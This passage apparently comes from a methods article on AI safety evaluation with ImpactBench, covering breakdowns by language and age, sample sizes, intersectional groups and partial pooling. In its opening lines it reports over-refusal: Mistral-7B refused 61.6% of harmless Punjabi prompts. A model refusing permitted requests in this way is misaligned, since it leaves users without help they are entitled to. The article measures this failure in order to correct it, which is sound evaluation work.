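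A model can also have a low share of safe answers for opposite reasons, because it gives dangerous advice or because it refuses harmless prompts. Mistral-7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi (61.6%), which lowered its share of safe answers. A breakdown by language should therefore report harmful and harmless prompts separately, just as ImpactBench separates positive and negative metrics.

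### Choosing groups and collecting enough data

An evaluator should choose which groups to compare before seeing the results. ImpactBench's 14 topics, two ages, two polarities and ten models give 560 possible pass rates, and anyone who searches through them will find some alarming ones. Listing the few comparisons that matter keeps the corrections for multiple comparisons manageable. Searching for unexpected problems is still worthwhile if the evaluator then uses new conversations to test any that turn up. If the test is large enough, the evaluator can search half of the scenarios and check the findings on the other half.

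The evaluator can also set a minimum size for each group. Estimating a pass rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 unrelated conversations, and estimating a difference between two groups with the same margin requires about 190 in each. The minimum should be a number of unrelated scenarios or metrics, whichever is the relevant cluster. ImpactBench's three negative creativity metrics are therefore far too few, although they supply 180 conversations. For groups below the minimum, publishing the counts with a warning is better than leaving the group out, since small groups may include the people for whom developers have done the least testing.

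Combinations of groups become small very quickly. Two ages, three genders, nine languages and 14 topics make 756 combinations. At 96 conversations each, one model would need more than 72,000, which is well above the total for all ten models in ImpactBench. Yet separate breakdowns by age and by language can miss a problem that affects only some combinations. In this example, each combination has the same number of conversations:

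| | English | Hindi | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Adults | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The pass rate is 80% for teenagers, adults, English and Hindi, so breaking it down by age or language alone shows no difference. But the rate is 20 points lower for teenagers writing in Hindi and adults writing in English than for the other two combinations. Evaluators can't test every combination well, so they have to choose those where earlier evidence or the severity of the harm gives reason for concern. They can run extra conversations for these combinations, then weight each combination by its share of real users so that the extra conversations don't distort the overall rate.

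### Adjusting the rates of small groups

Partial pooling, which moves small groups' pass rates towards the overall average, reduces false alarms but can hide a group that the model treats badly.

Suppose a model's average pass rate across many languages is 80%, and the languages' true rates have an estimated standard deviation of 5 points. In one language the true rate is only 40%, and the model passes 8 of 20 conversations. The sampling variance is $0.4 \times 0.6/20 = 0.012$ and the variance between languages is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The language's own result therefore gets a weight of $0.0025/(0.0025+0.012)$, or 17%, and the adjusted estimate is

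$$0.17 \times 40 + 0.83 \times 80 \approx 73\%.$$

A reader who saw only the adjusted figure would think this language was slightly below average. With 200 conversations and the same observed rate, the estimate would be 53%, still 13 points too high.

The adjustment hides a warning that is visible in the raw result. The Wilson interval for 8 passes out of 20 is 22% to 61%, which excludes both the average of 80% and the adjusted estimate of 73%. This suggests that the assumption behind the adjustment, that this language belongs to the same distribution as the others, is false. Besides publishing the raw counts, an evaluator could run more conversations in any group whose raw interval lies entirely below an acceptable rate. Some of these groups will turn out to be false alarms, but it is usually worth running a few hundred extra conversations to find the groups whose pass rates really are too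 low.
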